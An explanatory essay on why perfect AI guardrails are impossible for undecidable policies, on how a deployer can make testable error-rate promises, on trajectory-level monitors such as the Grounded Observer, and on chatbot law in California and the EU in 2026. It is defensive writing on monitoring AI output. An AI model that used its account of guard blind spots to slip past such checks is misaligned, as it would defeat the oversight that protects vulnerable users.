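In November 2026, Amer, Kinczel and Long proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* under what conditions a perfect guardrail is possible. In their model, a policy is a set of forbidden texts, and a guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output and either blocks or passes the output. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. A guard can meet either requirement alone by blocking everything or passing everything. For a language model that can produce every possible text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that a single algorithm can correctly determine, for every text, whether the policy forbids it.

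The proof in one direction is that, if such an algorithm exists, the deployer can run it on every output and block whatever it marks as forbidden.

For the other direction, suppose a perfect guard exists and someone wants to know whether the policy forbids a text w. The model can produce any text, so some prompt leads to w. A program can work through the combinations of prompts and random choices by the model until one yields w. It then runs the guard on that prompt and w, and the guard's verdict answers the question. The search and the guard together are therefore an algorithm that decides the policy.

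If no algorithm can decide whether a text violates the policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, adding a list of exceptions would make it perfect. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

### Phrases, effects and actions

Whether a reply contains a banned phrase is decidable, because software can scan the text for each phrase. The insurer can therefore guarantee that no reply will contain any phrase on a published list.

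A deployer cannot promise that a guard will judge every program correctly when the policy is defined by the program's effects. Suppose the assistant can write programs, and the insurer forbids any program that would delete customer records. For any harmless program P, the assistant could write a new program that runs P and then deletes the records. The new program deletes them only if P finishes. A guard that judged every program correctly could therefore determine whether each P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program.

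Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for messages that lead a reader to do harm, but only for an imaginary reader who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. As they point out, this isn't a theorem about persuasion, so it doesn't show how well software could predict a real widow's reaction.

Exact enforcement becomes possible again if the software controls the actions. A monitor that sees each command before it runs can stop every deletion, even though no guard can read every possible program and predict which ones will delete records. To stop the thief who poses as the widow, the insurer could have software hold every change of bank details until a member of staff approves it. The insurer could then keep the promise "Our assistant cannot change your bank details without a person's approval" in every case, provided the assistant has no other route to the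 database. The theft could still succeed if a member of staff approves the forged letter.

### What the theorem doesn't show

The theorem sets no minimum on everyday error rates, because the infinitely many mistakes may all be on texts that no customer will ever see. Amer and colleagues show that, for any policy, any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted replies less often than that rate. Such a guard passes the permitted texts on a finite list of likely replies and blocks everything else. No general method can build the list, though, because someone has to judge each text on it.

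Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover most chatbots, because they limit the length of their replies. A length limit leaves finitely many possible texts, so a perfect guard exists in principle, if only as a table listing the verdict for each text. Nobody could write that table out, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words. The theorem doesn't rule out a shorter program that gives the same verdicts, but it doesn't show how to find one.

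The result is therefore a good reason to distrust a vendor who promises perfection for every policy, but it doesn't justify giving up on guardrails or blocking more whenever there is doubt. Amer and colleagues argue that withholding permitted text can itself cause harm, for example when a crude filter blocks the only draft that asks the widow about suicide.

### Is there a set of offensive texts?

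The theorem assumes a policy has already been defined, but for tone and cultural respect nobody has settled which texts belong in it. Whether "He is with God now" offends depends on the reader, so the policy would have to cover combinations of text, reader and conversation, and people would still disagree about many of them.

A deployer can define a violation by a reply's wording or by human judgement. For example, an insurer could attach a list of religious words to the rule "no religious language unless the customer uses it first". The software can then enforce the rule perfectly, but it will let through "He's watching over you." Alternatively, the insurer could count a reply as disrespectful if at least three of five trained reviewers say it is after reading the whole conversation. This definition is closer to what customers care about, but the software can only predict the reviewers'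 verdict.

Disagreement also creates a kind of minimum error rate that the theorem doesn't. Suppose two equally qualified panels give different verdicts on 10% of replies. On each of those replies, any check must be wrong by one panel's standard, so its error rates against the two panels average at least 5%.

### From "never offends" to a promise someone can test

Amer and colleagues recommend writing the expected mistakes into the policy: which kinds are acceptable and how often, what sort of use and what sort of attacker the limits assume, and who examines the errors that occur. The insurer's slogan might become:

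> "Each quarter, fewer than 1% of the English replies we send to bereaved customers, and fewer than 1% of the Polish ones, will break our published condolence rules. A reply counts as breaking the rules if three of five independent reviewers say it does. Our checks will hold back fewer than 5% of acceptable replies. These figures cover ordinary use. Our head of customer care reviews every complaint."

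This promise is less catchy, but a customer or regulator could check whether it is true. The limit on held-back replies matters because the insurer could otherwise keep the first promise by sending almost no replies.

To test the 1% figure, the insurer could draw replies at random from those it sent and have the panel read them. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of finding no failures in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it is lower still for higher failure rates. Finding no failures in 300 independent replies therefore supports a rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. For any sample of n replies with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n.

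| Replies read | Failures found | Rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | Below 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | Below 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | Below 1.6% |
| 473 | 1 | Below 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | Below 0.1% |

The insurer needs a separate sample of this size for each language, since error rates can differ widely between them. If it spread 300 replies evenly over five languages, a clean result would support only an error rate below about 5% in each. To be 95% confident about all five languages at once, it could require 99% confidence in each, which takes 459 clean replies per language.

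Several mistakes can make a clean result look better than it is:

- **Related replies.** Three hundred replies from 30 conversations aren't 300 independent trials, because replies in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together.
- **Repairs.** If the team finds a failure and fixes the cause, it has to draw a new sample. It can't simply drop the failed reply and count the other 299.
- **Lenient reviewers.** If the panel notices only half of the real failures, no recorded failures in 300 supports a rate below about 2%, not 1%.
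- **A good model with a useless check.** If 0.5% of the assistant's drafts break the rules and the check catches none of them, the insurer still has a 22% chance of finding no failures in 300. To measure the check's miss rate, the insurer has to test it on replies known to break the rules.

If the assistant sends 10,000 replies a day, even a true rate of just under 1% means almost 100 bad ones. The insurer might accept that rate for clumsy condolences but would need a far stricter limit for missed signs of suicide.

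A promise about "ordinary use" doesn't cover attackers, who don't pick messages at random. Amer and colleagues give a lower limit of ασλ for the average loss per use, where α is the share of uses that are attacks, σ is the attacker's chance of success and λ is the smallest loss from a success. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attempt to steal a payout, a fifth of attempts succeed, and each success costs at least £10,000. The average loss is then at least £2 per conversation, even if the checks almost never fail with honest customers.

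### When every message passes and the conversation fails

A promise about individual replies is weaker than it sounds when someone has a long conversation. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of failing, a 20-reply conversation has about an 18% chance of at least one failure.

A conversation can also fail when every reply is acceptable on its own. Suppose the widow hints at despair in ten messages, and each time the assistant answers her question kindly and tells her to take her time. A reviewer might pass any one of these replies, but the assistant never asks whether she is safe.

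Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) argue in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that guardrails should control the course of a whole interaction. They describe systems that drift into an unsuitable role, gradually increase the emotional intensity of a conversation, or commit many small breaches of social norms. For example, a mental health assistant instructed to recommend professional help when a risk appears may fail to do so when the signs build up over several turns.

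Their remedy comes from robotics. A robot's learned controller may work well on average but still occasionally make the robot reach for a hot stove, so engineers add a separate layer that can override it. This layer estimates the robot's current state and permits only actions that are acceptable in that state, so the same action can be allowed at one moment and forbidden at the next. Engineers call the sequence of states and actions a trajectory, and they set limits on the trajectory as well as on single movements.

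For the widow, the state could include whether she has hinted at despair without the assistant addressing it, and how many replies it has sent since. The insurer could then set two rules. The reply after a hint must ask about it or offer to connect her with a person, and the software may not close the conversation while a hint remains unaddressed. Both rules apply even if no single reply contains dangerous words.

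Ramnauth and colleagues built a guardrail system called the Grounded Observer. One model proposes a reply, and a second, the observer, checks it against written constraints, taking into account the interaction so far. The system can filter the reply, have the first model write another, or redirect the conversation. The deployer can change the constraints without retraining the first model. The researchers applied it to small talk, autism therapy at home, and calming tense situations in schools. They report that it reduced drift, but they don't claim absolute guarantees, because the system has to estimate the state of the interaction, and social norms are hard to turn into precise tests.

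The insurer's two rules share a weakness because both depend on a guard model to recognise the hint. Software can count replies and keep a conversation open without error, but if the guard model misses the widow's remark, the state never changes and both rules are satisfied. The insurer can therefore make an exact promise about what happens after a flag, but only a statistical one about whether the flag appears. To test the statistical promise, reviewers should read whole conversations, so 300 trials means 300 conversations.

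### Legal duties in force in December 2026

California and the EU have chatbot rules in force, and more will follow in 2027. None of the duties below sets a maximum error rate.

| Duty | Who must comply | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California: AI notice and suicide protocol | Operators of companion chatbots | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| California: first set of extra duties for known minors | The same operators | In force until the end of 2026 |
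| California: Adam's Law, main duties | Operators that admit children | Start July 1, 2027 |
| EU: tell people they are dealing with AI | Providers | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| EU: machine-readable marks on AI output | Providers | In force, for older systems since December 2, 2026 |
| EU: notice of emotion recognition | Deployers | In force since August 2, 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts a bot "used only for customer service", so it probably doesn't cover the insurer's assistant. Eichen and Leong (2026) note in *Adam's Law* that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

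An operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law doesn't specify whether a remark as indirect as the widow's counts as expressing suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

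Governor Newsom signed a second law on September 10, 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), comes much closer to regulating tone. Operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from using excessive praise, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming a special relationship with the child. Some of these behaviors appear only over a whole conversation. The law also limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day.

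The new law seems to leave a six-month gap in the duties toward known minors. It deletes the earlier duties, such as a reminder to take a break every three hours, and that deletion has no delayed start date. Eichen and Leong say the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the replacement duties start six months later. The suicide protocol for all users continues throughout.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A company that buys a finished assistant is usually only a deployer, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count a company as a provider if it develops a chatbot in-house and runs it under its own name. An insurer that built its own assistant for EU customers would therefore have to give the notice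 itself. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains. The Act limits that term to systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. A check for distress would probably require a notice if it analyzed the widow's voice, but probably not if it analyzed only her typed words. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it left Article 50 largely unchanged, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*.

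From July 1, 2027, companion-chatbot operators in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. With the error rates of the suicide check described earlier, a million messages would produce 20,440 referrals, of which 450 went to people who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts. The total wouldn't include the 50 such messages that the check missed. The law also requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't say which methods qualify, as Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out. An operator could voluntarily publish how often its check misses such messages. If clinicians wrote 300 varied remarks like the widow's and the check caught them all, the operator could claim a miss rate below about 1% on remarks of that kind.
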